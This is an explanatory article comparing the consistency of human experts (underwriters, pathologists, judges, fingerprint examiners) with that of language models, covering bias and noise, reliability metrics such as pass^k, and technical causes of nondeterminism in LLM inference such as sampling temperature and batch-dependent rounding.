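# Should computers be more consistent than people? Reliability, human judgement and trust in AI tools

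## Consistency, accuracy and reliability defined

Most people expect a computer to give the same answer whenever they ask it the same question, but they accept some variation from a human expert. Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, fit neither expectation well. They run on computers, but they build each answer piece by piece from learned probabilities, so a user who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. How much that matters depends on what varies. People use "reliable" to describe several properties, and a system can have one without the others.

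Suppose a 72-year-old patient is coughing up blood and has a heart rate of 104. A doctor can estimate the risk of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, with a calculator and the revised Geneva score, a published rule that Heston and Hwang (2026) used as their benchmark in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*. The patient gets 1 point for being over 65, 5 for the heart rate and 2 for the blood, for a total of 8. Any total from 4 to 10 counts as intermediate risk. The same findings will add up to 8 again tomorrow. If they came to 11, people would blame the calculator rather than the difficulty of the case.

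People tolerate more inconsistency from a doctor who judges by eye. In the agreement study *Is This Contrast?*, specialists looked for blood on the same 30 brain scans on two occasions, and the median reader changed 2 judgements, which few patients would find shocking.

Heston and Hwang put the embolism question to Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. They asked it to rate each of the 384 combinations of findings that the score can distinguish as low, intermediate or high risk, and then ran the whole set again. The model put 102 combinations (26.6%) in a different category the second time. Yet when they asked it how many points each finding deserves, it gave the published values on all ten repetitions.

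### The same answer and the right answer

Consistency means giving the same result for the same case each time, whether or not the result is right. Accuracy is the share of results that are right or, for estimates, how close they come to the truth on average. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI, follows an international standard in defining accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". In practice, accuracy often has to be measured against accepted values. Heston and Hwang had no real patients, so they could check the model only against the score, not against the actual state of anyone's lungs. The model agreed with the score on 41.7% of profiles, averaged over the two runs, and gave the same result in both runs for 73.4%.

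Consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy, though a tempting one because anyone can measure it without an answer key. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which several small models answered medical questions under five styles of prompt. The most consistent model, Gemma 2, was also the least accurate. On 77 of 200 exam questions it chose the same wrong option all five times, so a user who checked its answer by asking again would have become more confident in a wrong answer. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports a similar result for eye charts on which every symbol pointed the same way. One model gave all the symbols on a chart the same label in 96% of trials, but was right about the direction 43% of the time.

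Consistency and accuracy are not entirely independent, although the study of small models concludes that they are. When a question has one right answer, a tool that always gives it must be consistent, and a tool that nearly always gives it can vary only a little. The two measures can differ only to the extent that the tool makes errors, but current tools make enough errors for them to differ considerably.

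What counts as "the same" answer is obvious for a sum, but someone has to decide it for a paragraph of advice. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots the same 150 questions about breathing problems twice and compared the clinical meaning of the replies. Two differently worded replies that both send the patient to an emergency department give the same advice, but a word-by-word comparison would have counted them as inconsistent.

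Robustness means keeping performance steady when wording, format or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Testing it involves rewording a question rather than repeating it. When Heston and Hwang described the same 384 patients in a second way, listing only the findings that were present and stating once that everything else was absent, agreement with the score rose from 41.7% to 62.6%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing flipped the answers to up to 23% of questions between right and wrong. A perfectly consistent program can still fail this test by giving one fixed answer to one phrasing and a different fixed answer to another. Users seldom type the same words twice, so in daily use they cannot tell whether an answer changed because of the new wording or would have varied anyway.

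### Bias, noise and the error equation

Psychologists who study human judgement use a second pair of terms, bias and noise, which also applies well to machines. Bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability, as Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with a shooting arcade in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. If a team's shots all land in the same spot away from the bull's-eye, the team is biased, and a spectator could predict where the next shot will land. The spectator couldn't do this for a noisy team, whose shots are scattered.

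Noise means only unwanted variation. Kahneman made an exception for film reviewers, since nobody wants them to be identical, and the same applies to a chatbot that suggests names for a cat. A hospital can suspect bias from one bad decision, but it can detect noise only by comparing several judgements of the same case. Kahneman mainly meant differences between people who do the same job, such as two underwriters who price the same policy, but the chatbot that gives different answers about the same patient shows noise within a single judge.

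One equation ties the two kinds of error together:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The left-hand side is the average of the squared errors. Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements, roughly their typical distance from their own average. Suppose a repair will really take 100 hours. A panel of experts gives estimates that average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The panel has no bias, so its mean squared error is 0² + 10² = 100. A crude rule that always predicts 106 hours has a bias of 6 and no noise. Its mean squared error is 6² + 0² = 36, much lower than the panel's, even though the rule is never right.

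That result depends on how much errors of different sizes matter. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, and the panel makes some large ones. If an estimate is useful only when it is within 5 hours of the truth, none of the rule's estimates are useful, while about 38% of the panel's are (assuming they follow a bell curve). If within 10 hours is close enough, all of the rule's estimates are useful, compared with about 68% of the panel's.

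Noise and bias also have different remedies. Averaging reduces noise but not bias. The average of three independent experts' forecasts has a mean squared error of about 33, which is lower than the rule's. Averaging three forecasts from the rule doesn't help, because each one is 106. But once somebody notices that the rule's forecast is 6 hours too high, they can subtract 6 and get a perfect forecast. The panel's errors have no consistent direction, so they can't be corrected this way.

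In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied the same decomposition to repeated runs of a single AI model, usually with at least 30 samples per question. They then calculated the fraction of the total error that came from variance, which is noise squared. A fraction of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a fraction of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency. A better model can have a higher fraction than a worse one, because the fraction doesn't measure how large the total error is.

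### Two tools that are each right 90% of the time

Many tasks can be scored only as success or failure, not by distance from the truth, and researchers use two measures for them. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run automatic checks on each attempt and keep one that works. In *τ-bench*, a test of AI customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. They meant it for jobs like customer service, where every caller with the same problem should get the right outcome.

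If a tool has a chance p of succeeding at a task and its attempts are independent, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026) and pass^k is p^k. Both are then averaged over tasks, and the order of these steps matters. For example, imagine that tool A has a 90% chance of being right on every question, while tool B is always right on 90 questions in 100 and always wrong on the other 10.

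| Measure | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 65.6% | 90% |

For tool A, the chance of four failures in a row is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so the chance of at least one success is 99.99%. The chance of four successes is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. Tool B scores 90% on every measure because extra attempts never change its result.

Judged by single-attempt accuracy alone, the two tools look identical. Pass@4 makes tool A look nearly perfect, but it is only if something can pick out the good attempt, not if a customer acts on the first reply. Tool B is far ahead on pass^4, but that score doesn't show that it fails the same 10 questions every time. The gap in pass^k also depends on k. At k = 8, tool A drops to 43%, while tool B is still at 90%.

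The error equation shows the same contrast. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, both tools have a mean squared error of 0.10. For tool A, 0.09 of that is variance and 0.01 is squared bias, while for tool B all of it is squared bias.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) favours tool B's pattern because people can plan around failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not around failures that change from run to run. This advantage depends on the owner knowing which 10 questions tool B gets wrong. They can then send those to a person and rely on tool B to answer the rest correctly. If the owner doesn't know, repeating the questions will never reveal them. Repetition does reveal tool A's errors, and a majority vote over three attempts removes most of them, since at least two attempts will be right 97.2% of the time. For a user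 who asks once and can't check the answer, the risk of error averages one in ten with either tool.

Real tools fall between A and B, and nobody knows p in advance, so testers must estimate it. Suppose a tool succeeds in 9 of 10 trials at one task. Yao and colleagues would count the groups of four trials that contain only successes, 126 out of 210, and report a pass^4 of 60%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) raises the observed success rate to the power k, which here would give 65.6%. Over many repetitions of the test, the counting method is correct on average, while the power method gives a somewhat high estimate, though the error shrinks as the number of trials grows.

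### Two uses of "reliability"

In current research, "reliability" has two main meanings. For some authors it means being right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test made of elementary questions, uses it for whether a model "consistently produces correct outputs" across repeated runs and close variants of a question. *BrainBench* (2026) uses the label "Consistency (Reliability)" for the fraction of questions that a model gets right in all ten runs. Such a score is easy to act on, but readers can't tell from a low one whether the model lacks the ability or has it and uses it erratically.

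Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure reliability separately from accuracy. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the tool's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks its constraints, and how bad the consequences are). Their formula for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the tool's success rate on that task, averaged over tasks. Tool A scores 0.64 and tool B scores 1, but a tool that got every question wrong would also score 1. They designed the measure this way to separate variation from ability, so a high consistency score doesn't by itself show that a tool is good. In response to the objection that a good enough model would be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at 100% accuracy but point out that current models are far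 from that.

Engineers have an older definition of reliability, which NIST also takes from the international standard: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues regard it as the eventual goal, but argue that it doesn't yet transfer directly to AI agents. Nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of requests an agent will receive, or the limits of its operating conditions.

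From here on, reliability means how dependably a tool gives acceptable results over repeated use under stated conditions. Consistency is one part of it, so a tool that always repeats the same wrong answer is consistent but unreliable. This definition is close to the engineers' and follows Kelly and colleagues on the main point, that results must be good as well as repeatable, but it doesn't require every attempt to succeed.

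Anyone who applies the definition to a particular tool must specify the conditions and what counts as "acceptable". The conditions include the questions people ask, so a user whose questions all fall among the 90 that tool B answers well will never see it fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes between an awkward phrase, an unresolved request and materially wrong advice, and says that anyone who sorts results into failures and successes must state which outcomes count as failures. A tester who counts all three as failures will report lower reliability than one who counts only the wrong advice, even from the same replies.

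## How consistent human judgement is

The specialists who changed 2 of their 30 judgements about brain scans were fairly consistent compared with other experts. Pathologists who diagnose skin biopsies change their minds far more often, and judges who read the same file can pass very different sentences. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein collected much of this evidence in their book *Noise* (2021) and divided the variation into three kinds.

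### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Level noise is variation in how severe or generous people are on average. In The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein gives the example of two judges who decide asylum claims, one strict and one lenient. Doctors differ in the same way. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience examined the same 792 suspicious skin lesions. One diagnosed invasive melanoma in 18.8% of them and another in 28.9%, a difference of about 80 lesions.

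Pattern noise arises because people weigh the features of a case differently. In Sunstein's example, Judge Williams is reluctant to give benefits to people with depression or anxiety but not to people with chronic pain, and Judge Johnson is the reverse. If they hear equal numbers of both claims, they may approve the same share overall, so comparing only their approval rates would not reveal the disagreement. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes research on real judges in which the judge who was stricter overall was frequently not the stricter one in a particular case.

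Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times. In *Our Noisy Minds*, an episode of the podcast Hidden Brain, Kahneman said that doctors prescribe more antibiotics late in the day, when they are tired, and that judges pass harsher sentences on hot days.

The Los Angeles Review of Books describes how total noise breaks down into these parts. As in the error equation, it is the squares that add up:

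noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The word "stable" distinguishes a person's lasting preferences from the mood of the day, which a single round of judgements mixes together. Suppose that a firm's price quotes have level noise of 20, stable pattern noise of 20 and occasion noise of 10. The squares of these add up to 900, so the total noise is 30. Removing all the occasion noise would reduce the total only to about 28, because differences between staff contribute much more.

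### The insurance company's audit

Kahneman became interested in noise while working with an insurance company. He and his co-authors call what they did there a noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same cases independently and the auditor measures how much their judgements differ. According to his remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), the company wrote realistic, routine cases about insuring financial firms against fraud. About 50 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, then priced each one.

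Kahneman measured the noise by taking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* gives an example in which one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700. The $7,200 difference is 55% of the $13,100 average.

*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports the same median difference for the underwriters, and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. The company's executives had expected about 10%, which was also the median answer when 828 senior executives in various industries were asked how much expert judgements vary. The executives were in effect imagining a panel like the repair experts in the earlier example, whose median difference would be roughly 10%. The underwriters' median difference was more than five times as large.

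The audit had no correct premiums to compare the quotes with, so it could measure noise but not bias. Errors in the quotes don't cancel out, because a quote that is too high loses the customer and one that is too low loses money on the contract. One senior executive estimated that the noise cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### Experts who judged the same case twice

If each underwriter prices each policy only once, researchers can't tell whether differences of opinion are lasting or temporary. To isolate the temporary differences, known as occasion noise, they have to show people the same case again without telling them it is a repeat.

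Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, tested how often 72 fingerprint examiners repeated their own decisions. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints that they had already compared about seven months earlier. For each pair, they could declare a match, rule one out, or reach no conclusion. They repeated their decision about 90% of the time when the prints came from the same finger and 86% of the time when they came from different fingers. They repeated 92% of the matches they had rated as medium difficulty or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated as difficult.

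Most of the changes were to or from "no conclusion". Examiners occasionally declared a match and later ruled it out, although Kahneman told Hidden Brain that this doesn't happen. Of 265 correct matches, examiners repeated 236, changed 20 to "no conclusion" and ruled out 9.

The examiners' mistakes were much less repeatable than their correct decisions. When the researchers retested 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly ruled out a match, the same examiner repeated the mistake in only 68 (30%). They also retested four false matches, and no examiner repeated any of them. A second look therefore catches many errors, as it did with the tool that was right 90% of the time on every question. A second examiner would catch an estimated 81% of the wrong exclusions, compared with 70% for the original examiner, because some examiners are more prone to this mistake than others.

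Pathologists were less consistent. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, sent 118 of them the same glass slides of skin biopsies twice, at least eight months apart, without telling them the slides were the same. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes, from harmless moles to thicker invasive melanomas. A pathologist's two diagnoses of a slide fell in the same class in 67% of cases. For diagnoses in the second class, such as moderately abnormal moles, the figure was 35%. The classes correspond to different treatments. A patient in the second class might have a margin of less than 5 mm of skin removed, while one in the third would have at least 5 mm removed.

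Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so the 67% is lower than it would be in ordinary practice. Only 10% of their slides belonged to the lowest class, compared with 83% of the biopsies at a large American health plan. After reweighting for this difference, they estimated that a panel of experienced pathologists would confirm about 83% of ordinary diagnoses. That figure measures agreement with a panel rather than with a pathologist's own earlier diagnosis, but it gives some idea of how much the choice of cases matters.

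How consistently pathologists read breast biopsies also depends on the case. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), 49 pathologists read 60 specimens twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer but only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia, an abnormality that is not cancer. Two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time, so a second reading by the same pathologist was only slightly more likely to match the first than a reading by a different one.

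### Parole before and after a meal

These studies show that occasion noise exists but don't explain what causes it. Hunger is a well-known possible cause. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on parole boards. Two food breaks divided the judges' day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after each break.

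This pattern is evidence of hunger or fatigue only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation.

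Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, showed that scheduling could also explain the decline in favourable rulings before lunch. Favourable rulings take longer than unfavourable ones, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will finish the session with short ones, which are mostly refusals. When Glöckner simulated judges who did this but were unaffected by hunger, their favourable rulings declined about as steeply as those of the real judges.

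The parole study is weak evidence that meals change rulings, because no judge in it decided the same case twice. A refusal that seems due to a tired judge could instead be due to a weaker application. The fingerprint and biopsy studies don't have this weakness, because the same people judged the same case twice.

### Missing facts and reasonable disagreement

Comparing judges is similarly difficult when they hear different cases. Hidden Brain cites a study by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues of asylum decisions in Miami, where one judge granted 88% of applications and another 5%. Their applicants may have differed, but they would have had to differ greatly to explain a gap of 83 percentage points.

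A noise audit measures consistency by giving every judge the same cases. In the best-known one, 208 American federal judges chose sentences for 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges typically differed by more than three years on the same case.

Critics of such studies object that hypothetical cases leave out parts of real ones. *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, criticised the study of federal judges for omitting advocacy, the lawyers' work of arguing for a particular defendant. Judges given only a few facts may also have to guess the rest, and two who guess differently might agree if they knew more. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, instead expect more disagreement between judges in real courtrooms, because real cases are more complex than short descriptions.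 Both arguments are plausible, and a study that uses short descriptions can't settle which is right.

*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) uses a better test of consistency, a Polish examination for future judges. The 232 candidates had six and a half hours to read a court file of more than 100 pages, sentence the defendant and justify the decision. Their careers depended on the result, yet they still disagreed widely. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% actual prison and 5% a fine. For one theft, some candidates would have dropped the case or imposed a fine of about the price of six Big Macs, while others would have sent the thief to prison for four months.

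Neither too little information nor a lack of effort can explain that spread. Inexperience might explain part of it, since people at the start of their careers may not know what sentences their colleagues usually pass. The exam was also on paper, so the objection about advocacy still applies.

Another objection is that two judges can know all the facts and still reasonably disagree about what punishment is for. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony points out that if two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. There is no correct sentence in the way there is a correct diagnosis. An audit can measure how much sentences vary, but calling that variation noise also requires deciding that a court's judges should all give the same sentence in the same case. Whether it is unfair when they don't is a separate question.

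This objection is much weaker against occasion noise. When a pathologist gives the same slide two different diagnoses, the inconsistency can't be explained by two people having different facts or values. Ulery and colleagues offer a partly reassuring explanation for such changes. Evidence varies by degrees, but fingerprint examiners must put it into categories, so a slight change in how they see a borderline print can change their decision. The court then receives a different report, though the examiner's view of the evidence may hardly have changed.

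### Why simple formulas often beat experts

Many professionals defend their discretion by saying that they respond to details a rule would miss. Researchers can test this for predictions by comparing them with what later happened. If responding to such details helps, experts should predict better than a formula that adds up a few facts the same way every time.

Experts seldom predict more accurately than statistical formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, for example about who would stay out of jail on parole. The statistical predictions were at least as accurate in every study. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the studies on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better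 in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, experts were about as accurate as formulas.

A formula can weight facts better than a person can, and it applies the same weights every time. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, separated these two advantages. He used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell from personality tests whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. For each psychologist, he worked out the weights that best reproduced that person's judgements, then used the resulting formula to make the diagnoses. He built the formula without using the patients' real conditions, and it kept the psychologist's mistaken weights, yet it was usually more accurate than the psychologist.

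Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, listed Goldberg's result alongside others, including one from a study in which University of Illinois students predicted graduate students' grades. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | Neurosis or psychosis | Graduate grades |
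|---|---|---|
| Human judges, on average | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Formulas copied from the judges | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Formulas with random weights | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Formula fitted to real outcomes | 0.46 | 0.57 |

For the diagnoses, replacing the judge with a formula that copied their judgements raised the correlation by 0.03, about a sixth of the 0.18 gained by using the fitted formula. For the grades, it raised the correlation by 0.17, about 70% of the fitted formula's gain of 0.24. The share of the advantage that comes from consistency therefore varies widely between tasks. These figures only approximate the effect of removing noise, because a copied formula discards any good reasoning that doesn't fit a weighted sum, as well as the judge's random variation.

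Dawes's weights were random except that each fact counted in the right direction, and they did about as well as weights copied from the judges. So the copied formulas can hardly have succeeded because of the judges' skill in weighing facts. Applying almost any sensible weights every time was enough to beat the people, which strengthens the case for consistency.

Experts usually still have to decide which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Meehl also recognised that they can notice a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out. His example was a person who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken a leg. But people think they see such exceptions too often, and Grove and colleagues' results suggest that making them doesn't usually improve accuracy overall.

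### Why people seldom notice

In most workplaces, one person judges each case once. A customer gets one quote from the insurer, and a defendant gets one sentence. Neither the person affected nor the person deciding can see what another underwriter or judge would have decided. Uhl told the Cambridge Institute of Criminology that someone can be the harshest judge in a district without knowing it, because they assume everyone else does the same.

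Organisations can miss how much their members' judgements vary, even when they discuss cases together. Kahneman and Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that one person usually prepares the case and steers the group, and that colleagues hold back their disagreement once the boss has spoken. When an investment firm had its analysts value the same company independently, the valuations of any two analysts differed by 44% on average, which surprised the firm's leaders.

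Experts' confidence is a poor guide to how consistent their judgements are. In Elmore and colleagues' study, 86% of the pathologists said they were at least moderately confident in assessing this kind of skin lesion. Elmore started the research after a biopsy of her own skin received three independent readings, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma, whereas most patients get only one reading.

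## Why ordinary software repeats itself and language models vary

Formulas beat the experts partly because they apply the same weights every time, and ordinary software is consistent in the same way. A payroll program multiplies an employee's hours by the hourly rate and subtracts tax according to a table. Neither step depends on the time of day or on how many other people the company is paying, so the same hours, rate and table always produce the same pay. Software that always produces the same output from the same input is called deterministic.

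Deterministic software can still be wrong, and it will repeat the same error every time. If a clerk enters one tax rate too high, the program will underpay everyone in that tax band each month until somebody corrects the table. In the error equation, this fault is all bias and no noise, so running the program again won't reveal it.

Whether a program is deterministic also depends on what counts as its input. When the government changes the tax rates, a payroll program calculates different pay for the same hours. The program is still consistent, because the tax table is one of its inputs. Similarly, most of the variation in a language model's answers to the same prompt comes from inputs that users can't see or control, such as a random number or how busy the server is.

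### Choosing the next word by chance

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The model then scores every token again, based on all the text so far, to produce the next one.

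Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with a customer-service agent that is handling a refund request and has only four possible next tokens. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The probabilities come from this formula, in which z is a token's score:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

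T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the scores affect the choice of token. The higher the temperature, the more often the model chooses a token other than the one with the highest score.

| Next step | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
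| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

To pick a token, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, any number below 0.637 leads to looking up the order, the next 0.202 of the range leads to escalation, and so on. Two runs of the same request will take different first steps 53% of the time, and about one run in 50 will deny the refund. At temperature 0.5, two runs will differ 24% of the time. Every later score depends on the tokens already chosen, so the difference can grow, and a run that escalates the case may never look up the order.

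Developers accept this randomness because text made only of the highest-scoring tokens can become repetitive. In principle, they can also control it. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number, called a seed, so reusing the same seed gives the same draws. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score. Either setting should make a language model as repeatable as a payroll program, but in practice neither does.

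### Rounding and the order of addition

Each score is the result of many additions, and computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,000 + 8 gives the correct answer, 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Repeating the additions in the same order always gives the same total, so the result varies only if the order does.

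Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, demonstrates this with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

Such tiny errors seldom change which token scores highest. They can when two tokens are nearly tied, and a long answer contains hundreds or thousands of choices, any of which might be close.

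### How other people's requests change an answer

Thinking Machines Lab showed that timing on graphics chips (GPUs), which run most language models, is mostly not why the order varies. The common explanation is that GPUs do many additions at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish. However, multiplying the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. Some GPU routines do combine results in the order they finish, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) still lists them as a cause. But in *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) agree with Thinking Machines Lab that language models don't use these routines when they generate text.

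The order of addition varies because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. With a large batch, each of the chip's processing units can work through a whole sum alone. With a small one, some units would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum between several units and then adds up the parts. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. No text leaks from one user to another, but a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

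The operator could still call the server deterministic, since the same set of requests always produces the same set of answers. But an individual user sends only one of those requests and can't hold the others constant.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, and the 992 later diverged from one another.

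The company then replaced the routines whose order of addition depended on the batch. In one part of the calculation, the usual software divides 1,000 stored tokens into however many equal parts will keep the chip busy. The new version always divides them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With the new routines, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused all the variation in that test, which covered only one prompt and one model.

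Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to a smaller model one at a time, then repeated them while other requests were arriving. Most pairs of replies matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had almost nothing in common, token for token. Replies with different wording can still reach the same conclusion. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the server load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

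A request can also get a different answer when the server handles it alone. Servers save their calculations for text they have already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. When they reuse these calculations, they process fewer tokens at once and may group the additions differently. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's responses, especially in models that reason at length before answering, where a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows.

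### Wording, history and updates

So far the user has sent exactly the same text each time, but the wording of a request can also vary. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which mean the same to a member of staff but consist of different tokens and so produce different scores. Order matters as well, because a language model processes each token using the tokens before it but not the ones after it. It can use a question while processing a long contract only if the question comes first. Rabanser and colleagues also test whether agents still work when a database returns the same fields in a different order or writes dates in another format.

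The question is usually only part of the model's input. Hydari and Iqbal list the other parts, which include the conversation so far, instructions from the company that runs the service, saved memories and any documents the software has retrieved. Someone who asks about chest pain after ten messages about indigestion has sent a different input from someone who asks in a new chat. An agent may also use the current time or a live database. If the deadline for a refund is Monday, the agent might approve a request that day and correctly refuse the same request on Tuesday.

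The system itself can change between two questions. OpenAI has told developers that it may alter the numerical set-up of its servers a few times a year, and it provided a code, called a fingerprint, that changes when the set-up does. Developers can check the fingerprint, but people using their apps normally don't see it. New versions of a model can bring larger changes. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns developers that requests that don't specify an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons, now run at medium instead of high. A business that switches to the new model may not tell its customers, who will at most notice that the answers are different, so someone has to retest the tool after updates.

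### Fixed settings

The simplest remedy is to set the temperature to 0 or fix the seed, but companies disagree about how well this works. Cohere's *Temperature* says that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". Google calls responses at that setting "mostly deterministic". Microsoft warns that answers, especially long ones, often vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. Anthropic tells developers that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. The Feynman test supports the more cautious claims.

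Many developers can no longer set the temperature to 0. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has rejected any request that changes the temperature, including requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the model in Heston and Hwang's embolism test. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says the model ignores custom temperatures, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the setting from their code. Users have noticed the same trend at OpenAI, where a forum post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, complains that the seed setting is being phased out and is missing from the newer interface.

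### Batch-independent computation

Fixed settings work much better if the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, but this makes the server slower. Thinking Machines Lab timed a small model producing 1,000 short replies on one GPU. It took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-independent version. Improving one component cut that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than with ordinary software. The company had not tried hard to make its version fast.

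Other developers soon took up the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, built it into their software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of their version at about 34%, but it can be much higher in other conditions. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, and the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines even though the other ten didn't need them, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

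Researchers spent much of 2026 trying to reduce this slowdown. In Gond and colleagues' method, the server generates text in the usual fast way, then recalculates recent tokens in fixed-size groups. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. It releases text to the user only after this check, and more than half of requests need no correction. Users who don't need repeatable answers can skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding batches so the calculation always has the same shape.

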